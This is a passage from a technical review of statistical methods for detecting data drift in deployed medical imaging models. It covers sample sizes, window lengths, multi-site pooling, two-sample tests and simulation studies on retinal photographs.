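The reference sample also has to be large enough. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives a test for data in categories, such as good and poor images. The test gives n reference cases and m live cases a combined weight of nm/(n + m), which is always smaller than n, however large m becomes. With only 100 reference examinations, the test would detect a rise in poor images from 10% to 15% less than half the time, even with unlimited live data.

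### Repeated patients and seasons

Dolin and colleagues list eleven common tests for comparing two samples, all of which assume independent cases. Using several images from one patient breaks this assumption. Suppose the clinic photographs both eyes, and a patient's two images are always both good or both poor. A test that counts them as separate cases treats the sample as twice as large as it is, and its false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 17%.

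The simplest remedy is to use one image per patient in each window. A clinic that wants to keep every image can multiply the required number of images by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. With two images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, it needs 1.5 times as many images.

Patients who return for another examination can also appear in both the reference and the live sample, which makes the two look more alike. Kore and colleagues left a 30-day gap between their samples, partly for this reason. Their 239,235 X-rays came from 78,542 patients, an average of about three each.

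Regular cycles can also raise alarms. Noori and colleagues logged predictions from a model in Ho Chi Minh City that warns when tetanus is getting worse. At night, 39.8% of its alerts had a predicted probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% during the day. A hospital that compared each night's alerts with daytime reference data would probably see a shift every time. However, the 3,406 records came from only 15 patients, so a few patients could account for much of the difference.

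Windows that cover complete days and weeks remove daily and weekly cycles, but annual cycles are harder to handle. Suppose 5% of a clinic's images are poor every summer and 15% every winter. In a reference sample that covers the whole year, about 10% are poor, so both seasons can trigger alarms even though nothing has changed since the year before. Comparing each winter with the previous winter solves this but leaves less reference data for each comparison. A clinic in its first year has no data from the previous year, so its staff should consider the season before they treat an alarm as a lasting change.

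### How many cases to collect

If the clinic records each image as good or poor, it can calculate how many examinations it needs. Let p₁ be the share of poor images in the reference data, p₂ the share after the change and p̄ their average. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the detection rate at 80%. For a rise from 10% to 15%, p̄ is 0.125 and the formula gives (0.917 + 0.393)² / 0.05², or about 686 examinations in each group. At 40 patients a day, the clinic needs about 17 working days to collect the live group.

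| Poor images rise from 10% to | Examinations in each group | Working days of live data | Loss of sensitivity | Extra missed patients per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3,840 | 96 | 0.4 points | 2 |
| 15% | 686 | 17 | 1 point | 5 |
| 20% | 199 | 5 | 2 points | 10 |
| 30% | 62 | 1.5 | 4 points | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.5 | 8 points | 40 |

The figures in the last row are rough, because a reference group of 20 would contain only about two poor images. Still, the shifts that take longest to detect here also do the least harm. A rise to 15% lowers sensitivity by one point, so in 17 days the service would miss about 0.3 more patients than usual. This would not hold for every signal, since the model might almost always fail on a rare kind of image.

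A larger reference sample allows faster detection. If the clinic used a full year of 10,000 examinations as its reference, it would need about 330 live examinations to detect the rise to 15%, which would take just over eight days.

All of these figures assume that the clinic records image quality correctly. Suppose it relies on software that recognises 80% of poor images and wrongly marks 10% of good ones as poor. A real rise in poor images from 10% to 15% then appears as a rise from 17% to 20.5%, and the clinic needs about 1,950 examinations in each group, or 49 days, to detect it. If the clinic doesn't record quality at all, it could wait for labels. Even if the labels arrived immediately, detecting the fall in sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.80 would take about 330 diseased patients in each group, or 165 working days.

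### Long and short windows

A long window can reveal small shifts, but only late, and it can delay the discovery of large ones. If the clinic checks its data only at the end of each 17-day block, a jump to 50% could go unnoticed for 17 days, although half a day's data would have been enough to detect it. A short window is more likely to miss small shifts. Compared with a full year of reference data, one day's 40 examinations would reveal a rise to 25% about 80% of the time, but a rise to 15% only about a quarter of the time.

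A gradual shift looks smaller when a window averages over it. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) consider a measurement whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. Splitting the data in the middle and comparing the two halves gives a difference of about 5, half the real change. They argue that whether an alarm goes off therefore depends partly on where the windows begin and end. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* also describes window comparisons as weak at finding small, gradual shifts, and favours charts that add up small deviations over time.

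The clinic could use two windows, checking each day for large changes and every four weeks for small ones. A four-week window contains 800 examinations, more than the 686 the clinic needs, and covers each weekday equally. But more checks increase the chance of a false alarm.

Short windows can cause false alarms even when the data haven't changed, if the alarm threshold ignores sample size. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from unchanged data for 30 simulated days and tested the population stability index, a measure from credit scoring, with a common fixed threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on fewer than two days with 200. The experiment used a single dataset of adults' incomes, but a clinic with 40 patients a day has reason to be wary of this index.

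How much a longer window helps also depends on the test. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that one test detected most shifts in satellite images even with the smallest window, while another needed far more images.

### Sites with few cases

The number of cases varies greatly even within one hospital group. The Mayo Clinic's least used tool runs three times a week on average and would need more than four years to collect 686 cases. Its busiest tool averages 8,158 runs a week and would need less than a day. A site with few cases can build a larger reference sample, monitor a few well-chosen attributes instead of hundreds of features, or accept that it will detect only large shifts. When X-ray numbers fell early in the pandemic, Kore and colleagues extended each window until it held 500 images. This keeps the sample size steady,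 but detection takes longer when a site has fewer cases.

Small sites can also pool their data. Ten clinics like the one in the example would together collect 686 examinations in less than two days, so they would soon detect a rise to 15% that affected all of them, perhaps after a software update. But if the rise affected only one clinic, the pooled share would increase from 10% to just 10.5%. Detecting that would take about 58,000 examinations in each group, or 144 days, whereas the affected clinic could detect its own rise in 17 days. Pooling works best among sites that share a likely cause of change, such as the same camera model, and each site should still check its own data. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) describes a simulated system that keeps separate reference data for each clinical site.

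Sites can pool results without exchanging patient records. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested processes images at each hospital and shares only aggregate results. For the comparison of poor images, each clinic would need to send only its total number of examinations and the number that were poor in each window.

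## Statistical tests for comparing live data with reference data

Once a hospital has chosen what to record, it can use a two-sample test to decide whether a live sample differs from the reference sample by more than chance would explain. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the test in four steps. The hospital first sets an acceptable false alarm rate, usually 5%. It then computes the test statistic, a single number that measures how different the two samples are. Next, it calculates the p-value, and it declares a shift if the p-value is below the chosen rate.

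Of the main tests, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses one number per case, while maximum mean discrepancy and classifier tests can compare hundreds of features or whole images.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the distribution of a single number, such as a risk score, and does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. For each value z, let F_P(z) be the share of reference cases that score z or less, and F_Q(z) the same share among live cases. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

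D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|.

If nothing has changed, D exceeds the following threshold with a probability of about α:

D_α = √(½ ln(2/α)) × √((n + m)/(nm)),

where n and m are the numbers of reference and live cases. With 200 cases on each side and α = 0.05, the threshold is 1.358 × 0.1, or about 0.136. Suppose 120 of 200 reference patients have a risk score of 0.2 or less, but only 92 of 200 live patients do. The shares are 0.60 and 0.46. If that gap of 0.14 is the largest, the test just raises an alarm.

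Many models return several scores per case. The retinal model that Koch and colleagues monitored in their 2024 study gives one for each of five grades of disease. Five separate tests at 5% would produce at least one false alarm up to 23% of the time if the scores were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each of the five runs at 1%. This raises the threshold to about 0.163, so the gap of 0.14 no longer counts as a shift.

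The corrected threshold grows very slowly with the number of tests. For five outputs, a hospital needs about 288 live cases and 288 reference cases to bring the threshold back down to 0.136. For 512 internal features, the threshold with 200 cases of each kind is only about 0.22. But the correction allows for the worst case, in which false alarms on different scores never coincide. A model's scores are usually correlated, so the real false alarm rate is often below 5%, and the test misses some shifts that a less strict correction would find.

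A subgroup shift may produce only a small gap. If the share of poor images in the invented screening service rises from 10% to 15%, the true gap is only 0.05, even for a sharpness score that separates good and poor images perfectly. The threshold does not fall that low until each sample has about 1,475 images, whereas comparing the recorded shares of poor images directly requires 686 per sample. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for general use with moderate samples, but prefer the Anderson-Darling test when rare events matter, because it gives more weight to the extremes of the distribution.

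Testing each number separately also misses changes in how the numbers relate. Suppose most blurred photographs used to come from older patients and now come from younger ones, while the overall shares of blurred photographs and older patients stay the same. Separate tests on age and sharpness would not detect this change, however many cases the clinic collected.

### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection is a two-sample test on the outputs of a prediction model, usually the one being monitored. The hospital does not need to see the model's internal workings or train anything new. Lipton and colleagues proposed it for label shift, where they could prove that it works.

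The screening service shows why. With a sensitivity of 0.88 and a false flag for 10% of healthy patients, the share of patients the system flags is

0.88π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.78π,

where π is the share with the disease. Under label shift, sensitivity and the false flag rate stay fixed, so the flagged share changes exactly when π does. If π doubles from 5% to 10%, the flagged share rises from 13.9% to 17.8%. The argument fails only if the model flags diseased and healthy patients equally often, because the 0.78 would then be zero.

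For a model with more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues require the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class, to be invertible. Roughly, this means that no class's pattern of answers is a mixture of the other classes' patterns. Every class in the live data must also occur in the reference data.

When the output is a category and not a score, the usual choice is a chi-squared test. It compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if both samples had the same distribution:

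X² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

If the service flags 139 of 1,000 reference patients and 178 of 1,000 live ones, E is 158.5 flags in each sample. X² is 5.7, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test raises an alarm.

Lipton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from one sample. When they removed half, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's outputs detected the change more often than a test on the raw images. The output test also became more sensitive as they trained the model further, so it tends to work better with a better model, at least for label shift.

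The guarantee does not extend to other kinds of shift. Inputs with the same distribution produce outputs with the same distribution, so a real change in the outputs always means that the inputs have changed. But the inputs can change while the distribution of outputs stays the same. When half of its images become poor in quality, the service misses many more patients, but the share it flags hardly changes.

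### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares cases in pairs, so it can use many features at once. If reference and live cases come from the same distribution, a live case should on average be as similar to a reference case as two reference cases are to each other.

A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures the similarity of two cases. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For reference cases x₁, …, xₙ and live cases y₁, …, yₘ, the standard estimate is

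MMD² = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums each cover pairs of different cases within one sample, and the last covers all pairs with one case from each sample. The estimate of MMD² is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the live sample, minus twice the average similarity between them. It can fall slightly below zero when the samples are alike.

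Suppose three reference images have sharpness scores of 1, 2 and 3, three live images have scores of 5, 6 and 7, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Two scores that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.607, and two that differ by 2 have a similarity of 0.135. The average similarity within each sample is (0.607 + 0.607 + 0.135)/3 = 0.450. The nine pairs between the samples are all at least 2 apart, so their average similarity is lower, at 0.018. MMD² is therefore 0.450 + 0.450 − 2 × 0.018 = 0.864.

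MMD can detect changes that leave the average the same. For example, half of all reference scores might be 4 and half 6, while half of all live scores are 2 and half 8. Both averages would be 5, but the true MMD² would be 0.93. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Statisticians call a kernel with this property "characteristic".

Even with this property, the number of cases the test needs depends on the kernel. If the kernel is so narrow that it gives every pair of different scores a similarity near zero, MMD² is also near zero whatever the data. If it is very wide, the test mostly detects changes in the averages. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between cases in the combined sample. This works well for simple data, but when the cases are images with thousands of pixels, most of the distance between two of them may be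 unrelated to the shift.

The number of pairs also grows quickly with sample size. Two samples of 1,000 images make about two million pairs. Koch and colleagues had to shrink their retinal images from 512 × 512 pixels to 96 × 96 for this test because the calculation needed too much memory at full size.

### Permutation tests

An MMD² of 0.864 means little without a threshold, and no simple table provides one because the threshold depends on the data and the kernel. A permutation test finds the threshold by shuffling the labels "reference" and "live" among the cases. If the distribution hasn't changed, shuffling the labels should not systematically change MMD².

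The hospital pools the two samples, deals the cases at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the statistic again. It repeats this N times and counts the number of shuffles, b, in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + N).

If 24 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the observed value, p is (24 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.025, and the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

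The extra 1 counts the real arrangement, which is as likely as any other if nothing has changed. The algorithm printed in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses b/N, which can give an impossible p-value of zero. The difference is negligible with hundreds of shuffles, but with only ten, b would be 0 about one time in eleven even without a shift, so b/N would have a false alarm rate of 9%.

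A permutation test also shows when a sample is too small to reach statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide the six sharpness scores into two groups of three. The real division and the same division with the groups exchanged both give the largest possible MMD². Chance would therefore produce a value this large 10% of the time, so the test cannot reach the 5% level even though the samples don't overlap. With four scores in each group, there are 70 divisions, and complete separation would have a p-value of about 0.03.

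Shuffling keeps the false alarm rate of a single check at the chosen level for any statistic, but a hospital that checks every week needs a further correction. Shuffling also assumes that cases are independent, so a clinic that photographs both eyes of each patient should keep each pair of images together. A test with the correct false alarm rate can still miss shifts. If the chosen level is 5% and the statistic does not respond to a shift, the test will detect that shift only 5% of the time.

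### Deep kernels

Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to find a suitable kernel. They illustrated the problem with two samples. The first forms nine round clusters, and the second forms clusters with the same centres, each stretched in its own direction. A Gaussian kernel treats all directions and all clusters alike, so a test that uses one needs many points to detect the difference. A better kernel would measure similarity differently in each cluster.

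Their kernel has the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ is the network that turns an image into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original image. The small constant ε ensures the kernel stays characteristic even if training goes badly.

The network is trained to maximise MMD²/σ, where σ measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample when a shift is present. With large samples, this ratio largely determines the detection rate. The network must be trained on one part of the data and the test run on another. Otherwise the network could learn chance differences between the two samples, which would then count as evidence of a shift.

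The deep kernel's benefit varied with the data. Liu and colleagues compared real handwritten digits with ones from an image generator, using 400 of each. The deep kernel detected the difference in 99.6% of trials, while a Gaussian kernel with an optimised width detected it in 36.3%. On particle physics data with 3,000 cases in each sample, the rates were 40.3% and 37.6%, which do not clearly differ.

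They also tested CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected to match a standard test set as closely as possible. Image models were less accurate on the new photographs. The creators of CIFAR-10.1 suspected a shift, but their test had not found one. The deep kernel detected a difference in 74% of runs with about 1,000 test images from each set. The earlier result shows that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no shift has occurred if the monitor's detection rate is unknown.

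### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a neural network can learn to tell live images from reference images. If the two distributions are the same, no network can do better than chance on images it has not seen.

The hospital splits both samples in two. It trains a network on one half of each, with "reference" and "live" as the answers to predict, so it needs no diagnoses. It then applies the network to the held-out images and compares the average scores. For m held-out images from each side, the statistic is

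t = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ),

where f is the network's raw score, higher for images that look like reference data. A permutation test supplies the threshold. Only the held-out scores need shuffling, so this takes little time. If the hospital had trained and tested on the same images, it would have to train a new network for every shuffle.

An older version of the test counts how many held-out images the network classifies correctly. With 100 images from each dataset, guessing would give about 100 correct answers, and 113 or more would occur about 4% of the time. This test is easy to explain, but it treats low-confidence and high-confidence answers alike, which Liu and colleagues point out makes the result much more variable. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that the statistic can take only a limited number of values, which lowers the detection rate, and that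 using part of the sample for training makes the test unsuitable for small datasets.

When a shift affects only a subgroup, even a good classifier may barely beat chance at telling live images from reference images. Suppose the share of poor images rises from 10% to 15% and the classifier recognises poor images perfectly. Its best strategy is to label every poor image live and every good one reference, which is correct for 15% of live images and 90% of reference images, an average of 52.5%. To detect this small difference from chance 80% of the time, the clinic needs 686 held-out images per side, the same number as for a direct comparison of image quality. If it uses another 686 per side for training, it needs 1,372 live images, which takes 34 working days to collect instead of 17. However, the clinic doesn't have to know in advance that image quality is what changed.

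The network can learn only from changes present in its training images. If a clinic trains it in January and a camera fault begins in March, the network may miss the fault. The clinic therefore has to train a new network, or a new deep kernel, for each comparison. It should also keep all of a patient's images in the same half. Otherwise the network may recognise patients it saw in training, which will look like evidence of a shift.

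The classifier test is closely related to MMD. MMD is the largest difference between a function f's averages on the two distributions, across all the functions f that the kernel allows. A classifier test fixes one f using the training images, which Liu and colleagues show is the same as using MMD with the kernel f(x)f(y). A deep kernel test fixes only the features during training and chooses f using the held-out images. This uses the data more efficiently in principle, but may not in practice.

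### Why detectors for single images miss subgroup shifts

Out-of-distribution detectors judge one image at a time, whereas two-sample tests need a whole sample. They score how familiar each image looks and flag any that score below a threshold, which is usually set so that 95% of reference images pass. A detector can therefore stop an unreadable photograph before anyone relies on the model's answer.

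In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) tested the detector ODIN on both kinds of change. ODIN relies on the confidence of a model's prediction. It first adjusts the image slightly and rescales the model's scores, which widens the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images.

In one experiment, the model was trained on handwritten digits without any fives, and the live data contained only fives. ODIN flagged 80% of them. In the other, the training data included all ten digits, and the live data was again only fives. Fives therefore went from roughly a tenth of the images to all of them, which is an extreme subgroup shift. ODIN flagged 4%, slightly less than the 5% of ordinary reference images that it flags by design. Other detectors and other shifts gave similar results.

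A better detector would not solve this problem. The reference data in the second experiment included fives, so a detector that accepted them was working correctly. The frequency of fives had changed, which cannot be determined from a single image.

A hospital can still use the familiarity scores by comparing their distributions in the live and reference samples. In the second experiment, the AUROC was 0.44 rather than 0.5 because the fives scored as slightly more familiar than the average digit. A test on the ranks of the scores would detect a difference of that size about 80% of the time with roughly 360 images in each sample. However, this is a two-sample test, with the detector supplying just another representation of the images.

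Detectors are inconsistent even on unusual images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports a study of 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images, in which performance changed with the colour of an artefact in the image. Methods that use a network's internal features lost more performance than those that use its confidence. A detector that finds a mark of one colour may therefore miss a similar mark of another. Artefacts of this kind don't appear in the recorded attributes either, so a hospital would have to test its detector on several variants of an artefact.

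### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

The practice of monitoring a model's own outputs owes much to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compared many combinations of representation and test. The researchers simulated shifts of various sizes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs) by adding noise, rotating or enlarging images, removing part of one class, and altering images deliberately to mislead the model. Each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images.

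The representations ranged from raw pixels to the outputs of a trained model. Some came from autoencoders, networks that compress an image, in this case into 32 numbers. The table gives the share of all simulated shifts that each of four combinations detected, by number of live images.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the model's output scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
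| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier test, by accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that a model that returns scores can also be used to detect shift. They were surprised that separate tests of each feature with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD, which tests all the features together. This is probably partly because the Bonferroni threshold grows slowly as tests are added.

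The averages depend on which shifts Rabanser and colleagues chose to simulate. Large changes to the images were easy to detect, but the removal of part of one class was hard to detect. With 1,000 live images, tests on the model's output scores detected such a removal only 40% of the time. Shifts that affected 10% of the images were also hard to detect, and they suggested that a detector that checks each image individually might work better for these. Such a detector would work if the affected images looked unlike anything in the reference data, but not if the shift only made one kind of ordinary image more common.

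One result showed that sensitive tests can detect harmless shifts. MNIST's training and test sets are supposed to be a random split of the same material, but the tests found a shift between them. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The statistical evidence for this difference was very strong, but the difference did not harm the model.

Later chest X-ray results from Kore and colleagues support the part of the recommendation about monitoring a model's outputs, although the study used MMD instead of separate tests.

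Koch and colleagues' 2024 study of retinal images found a different ranking. The classifier test did best overall, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs were less sensitive to most shifts. The output tests did well when patients had other eye diseases, which plausibly changed the model's predictions. Koch and colleagues attributed part of the tests' weakness to the Bonferroni correction. With five outputs, however, the correction raises the required sample size by less than half, so the choice of representation probably mattered more. The outputs of a model trained to grade disease need not retain information about anything else in the image.

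The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rabanser and colleagues measured the classifier by its accuracy, which is less sensitive than comparing average scores. In their study, the classifier's disadvantage was greatest with 100 images or fewer and narrowed as the samples grew. Koch and colleagues compared average scores and gave the network at least 500 training images from each side for most shifts, and 30,000 for the hardest. A new clinic could therefore begin with tests on the model's outputs, which work from the first week, and add a classifier test once it has enough images to train one.

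The disagreement about deep kernels is harder to settle. Liu and colleagues found that they did better than classifier tests on most of their datasets, while Koch and colleagues found that they did clearly worse on retinal images. Koch and colleagues used smaller images for the deep kernel test, but this was not the main reason, because the classifier test still did better on most shifts with images of the same reduced size. They suspect that researchers have more experience training classifiers.

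The training goal may also partly explain the retinal results. Koch and colleagues trained their kernel to maximise MMD alone, leaving out σ, which had brought no benefit in their earlier work. When Liu and colleagues made the same change, the average detection rate on four datasets fell from 76% to 65%, about the same as the 66% for a test comparing average classifier scores. Until someone compares both versions on the same medical images, the retinal results are evidence only against this way of training a deep kernel.

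The table lists the data each method needs and the shifts it can detect. None of the methods uses live labels, so none can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

| Test | Training data needed | Labels needed | Detects well | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the model's outputs | None beyond the monitored model | None beyond those used to train the model | Label shift and other changes that alter predictions | Changes that leave the outputs alone, or alter only how they relate to each other |
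| MMD with a fixed kernel | None, if the features already exist | None | Broad changes across a moderate number of features | Subtle changes in whole images |
| MMD with a deep kernel | Reference and live images | None | Complex changes, if training succeeds | Shifts that begin after training; subtle shifts in retinal images |
| Classifier two-sample test | Reference and live images, often hundreds or thousands of each | None | Subtle changes that nobody recorded or expected | Many shifts when samples are small; shifts that begin after training |
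| Out-of-distribution detector for single images, such as ODIN | Reference images | Reference labels, to train the model | Single images unlike anything in the reference data | Subgroup shifts |

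## How sensitive the tests are: retrospective simulation studies

If a clinic records each image as good or poor, a formula gives the number of examinations it needs to detect a change. No such formula exists for a test that uses a neural network to compare whole photographs, because nobody knows in advance how clearly a shift will show in the network's features. Researchers instead estimate the detection rate by simulating shifts of a known kind and size in archived data and counting how often the test detects them.

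### How to run a simulation

Suppose the invented screening service has an archive of 10,000 examinations, 10% of them with poor images. Its staff want to know whether a classifier test would detect a rise to 15%. They could proceed as follows:

1. Leave out any examinations that trained the prediction model. Divide the rest by patient into a reference pool and a live pool, so that nobody appears in both.
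2. Draw 700 reference examinations at random.
3. Draw 700 live examinations, choosing a poor image with a probability of 15% each time. The number of poor images will then vary around 105, as it would in the clinic. To simulate a change in the images themselves, alter ordinary ones instead, for example by blurring them.
4. Run the whole monitor on the two samples, including any training it needs, and note whether it raises an alarm.
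5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new draws, ideally hundreds of times. The share of runs with an alarm is the detection rate.
6. Do the same with live samples that keep the original 10% of poor images. The share of runs with an alarm is now the false alarm rate.
7. Vary the sample size and the strength of the shift to find where detection becomes unreliable.

Ten repetitions are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If a test detects a shift in 8 of 10 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. With 800 detections in 1,000 runs, the range narrows to about 77–82%. In 1,000 runs without a shift, a test at the 5% level should raise roughly 37 to 63 false alarms. A count of 120 would suggest a mistake, such as treating both eyes of a patient as independent cases.

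Runs without a shift can also set the alarm threshold. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs of stable operation for each finding in their study of two commercial chest X-ray tools, and chose the threshold that about 5% of the runs crossed. This fixes the false alarm rate but doesn't measure the detection rate. They later detected few changes, which could mean either that the tools were stable or that the monitor was insensitive.

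Changing the share of one attribute usually changes the shares of others. When Kore and colleagues added X-rays of patients with pneumonia, they expected lung opacity to become more common because it is a sign of pneumonia. They therefore listed every other attribute whose share changed by more than a set tolerance. Without such a list, a team might think its monitor had detected a change in age when it had detected an increase in inpatients.

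Archived cases usually have labels, which the monitor doesn't use. A team can calculate the prediction model's performance on each shifted sample from these labels and check whether the shifts its monitor misses reduce that performance.

Simulation results can be reproducible. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on monitoring in e-commerce, repeats the experiments on small photographs and handwritten digits from *Failing Loudly*. Across three tests, its detection rates differ from the originals by an average of three to five percentage points. Average detection rates can hide large differences between datasets and types of shift. With 1,000 images, all three tests always detected a combined change in images and labels on the digits, but only about 60% of the time on the photographs. When the images had been altered deliberately to mislead the model, the two Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests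 detected none of the changes to the photographs and maximum mean discrepancy detected 7%. These last figures come from 15 comparisons each, so 7% is a single detection. A test with a true detection rate of 10% would detect nothing in 15 attempts about a fifth of the time.

### Subgroup shifts in retinal images

Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs that the company EyePACS had collected from 31,805 patients in California. They first trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy and compared its performance across patient groups. Its sensitivity for referable disease (moderate or worse) was 0.66 overall, but ranged from 0.50 among Native American patients to 0.79 among Indian patients. A clinic that mainly served one of these groups could therefore see a sensitivity very different from the overall figure.

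The lowest sensitivity, for Native American patients, is uncertain. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for this group imply that only about 45 of its 261 test images showed referable disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. But sensitivity was also low for White patients, at 0.54, and they supplied 2,977 test images, so the differences between groups are unlikely to be only noise. Koch and colleagues built the model to motivate and test the monitors, and they say it would need a better balance of sensitivity and specificity before anyone used it on patients.

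In the simulations, the reference data kept the full mix of patients, while the live data came entirely from one subgroup. One live sample contained only images of merely adequate quality, which made up about 40% of the reference data. Another contained only patients with co-morbidities (other eye diseases such as cataract or glaucoma), who made up 10%. A third contained only women, who made up 60%. Other runs used live patients from a single ethnic group.

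With 500 training images and 500 test images from each side, the classifier test detected the quality and co-morbidity shifts in every run. The table below gives detection rates for different numbers of test images after training on 1,000 images. It also includes the classifier test on images reduced to the size the deep kernel test used.

| Live data and method | 30 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
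|---|---|---|---|
| Co-morbid patients only: classifier, full size | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Co-morbid patients only: classifier, reduced size | 45% | 94% | 100% |
| Co-morbid patients only: deep kernel, reduced size | 31% | 40% | 100% |
| Adequate quality only: classifier, full size | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| Adequate quality only: classifier, reduced size | 14% | 45% | 98% |
| Adequate quality only: deep kernel, reduced size | 11% | 15% | 42% |
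| Women only: classifier, full size | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Women only: classifier, reduced size | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| Women only: deep kernel, reduced size | 8% | 12% | 18% |

With 100 test images, shrinking the images nearly halved the classifier's detection rate for the quality shift, but with 500 it barely reduced it. A smaller image loses much of the detail that distinguishes an excellent photograph from an adequate one.

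Network size mattered even more. The standard classifier was ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers. With 100 test images, it detected the quality shift 81% of the time, and the smaller ResNet-18 detected it 74% of the time. A network with four convolutional layers detected it 6% of the time, which is about the false alarm rate, and 18% of the time with 500 images. A hospital that used a very small network to save computing time could therefore miss most shifts of this kind.

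The classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect the change in patients' sex 79% of the time. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the task was evidently hard for the network too. A clinic that saw 40 patients a day and took one image of each would need three years to collect that many live images. If it recorded each patient's sex instead, about 16 patients in each of the two samples being compared would be enough to detect a change from 60% women to 100%.

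This insensitivity would have done little harm here, because the model performed similarly for men and women. Its sensitivity was 0.66 and its specificity 0.98 for both sexes. Its accuracy on the five grades was 0.85 for men and 0.88 for women, and on referable disease it was 0.93 and 0.94. Another model might perform worse for one sex even though the difference between the images was just as hard to detect.

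The shifts that the test found easily are also less clearly harmful than they first appear. Five-grade classification accuracy was 0.84 for images of adequate quality and 0.87 for the whole collection, but sensitivity for referable disease was 0.66 in both. Accuracy at detecting referable disease was lower for co-morbid patients than for other patients (0.90 against 0.94), but sensitivity was much higher (0.82 against 0.58).

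Accuracy can fall while sensitivity rises because accuracy depends on the proportion of patients who have the disease. The published figures imply that roughly 40% of images from co-morbid patients showed referable disease, compared with about 10% of images from other patients. The model is much better at identifying healthy patients than diseased ones, so its accuracy is lower in a group with more disease. It would miss about 70 cases of referable disease in 1,000 images from co-morbid patients and about 40 in 1,000 images from other patients, even though it is less likely to miss any given case in the co-morbid group. Whether the shift counts as harmful depends on which of these measures the manufacturer has promised to maintain.

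Unreadable images were the easiest to detect. Koch and colleagues had excluded 7,767 photographs of insufficient quality from the reference data and used them to simulate out-of-distribution cases. The classifier test detected them in every run with 100 training images and about 50 test images from each dataset. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the grading model's outputs also needed about 50 test images, but no training on live data. The deep kernel test needed 100 training images and about 200 test images.

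In the ethnicity results, the difficulty of detecting a change depended heavily on the group's share of the reference data. The classifier test perfectly detected a change to only White patients after training on 100 images, and a change to only African or only Asian patients after training on 500. It needed 2,000 images to detect a change to only Latin American patients almost perfectly, and neither of the other methods could detect that change.

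Latin American patients already supplied 69% of the reference images, so the change to 100% was relatively small. If a group makes up a share s of the reference data and the live data contain nobody else, then

Q − P = (1 − s)(P_group − P_others).

The factor 1 − s is 0.31 for Latin American patients and 0.89 for White patients, who supplied 11% of the images. The number of test images needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so even if both groups were equally distinctive, detecting a change to only Latin American patients would take about eight times as many images as detecting a change to only White patients. Women made up a smaller share than Latin American patients, so the change to only women altered the mix more. It was still much harder to detect, which suggests that these images differ less by sex than by ethnicity.

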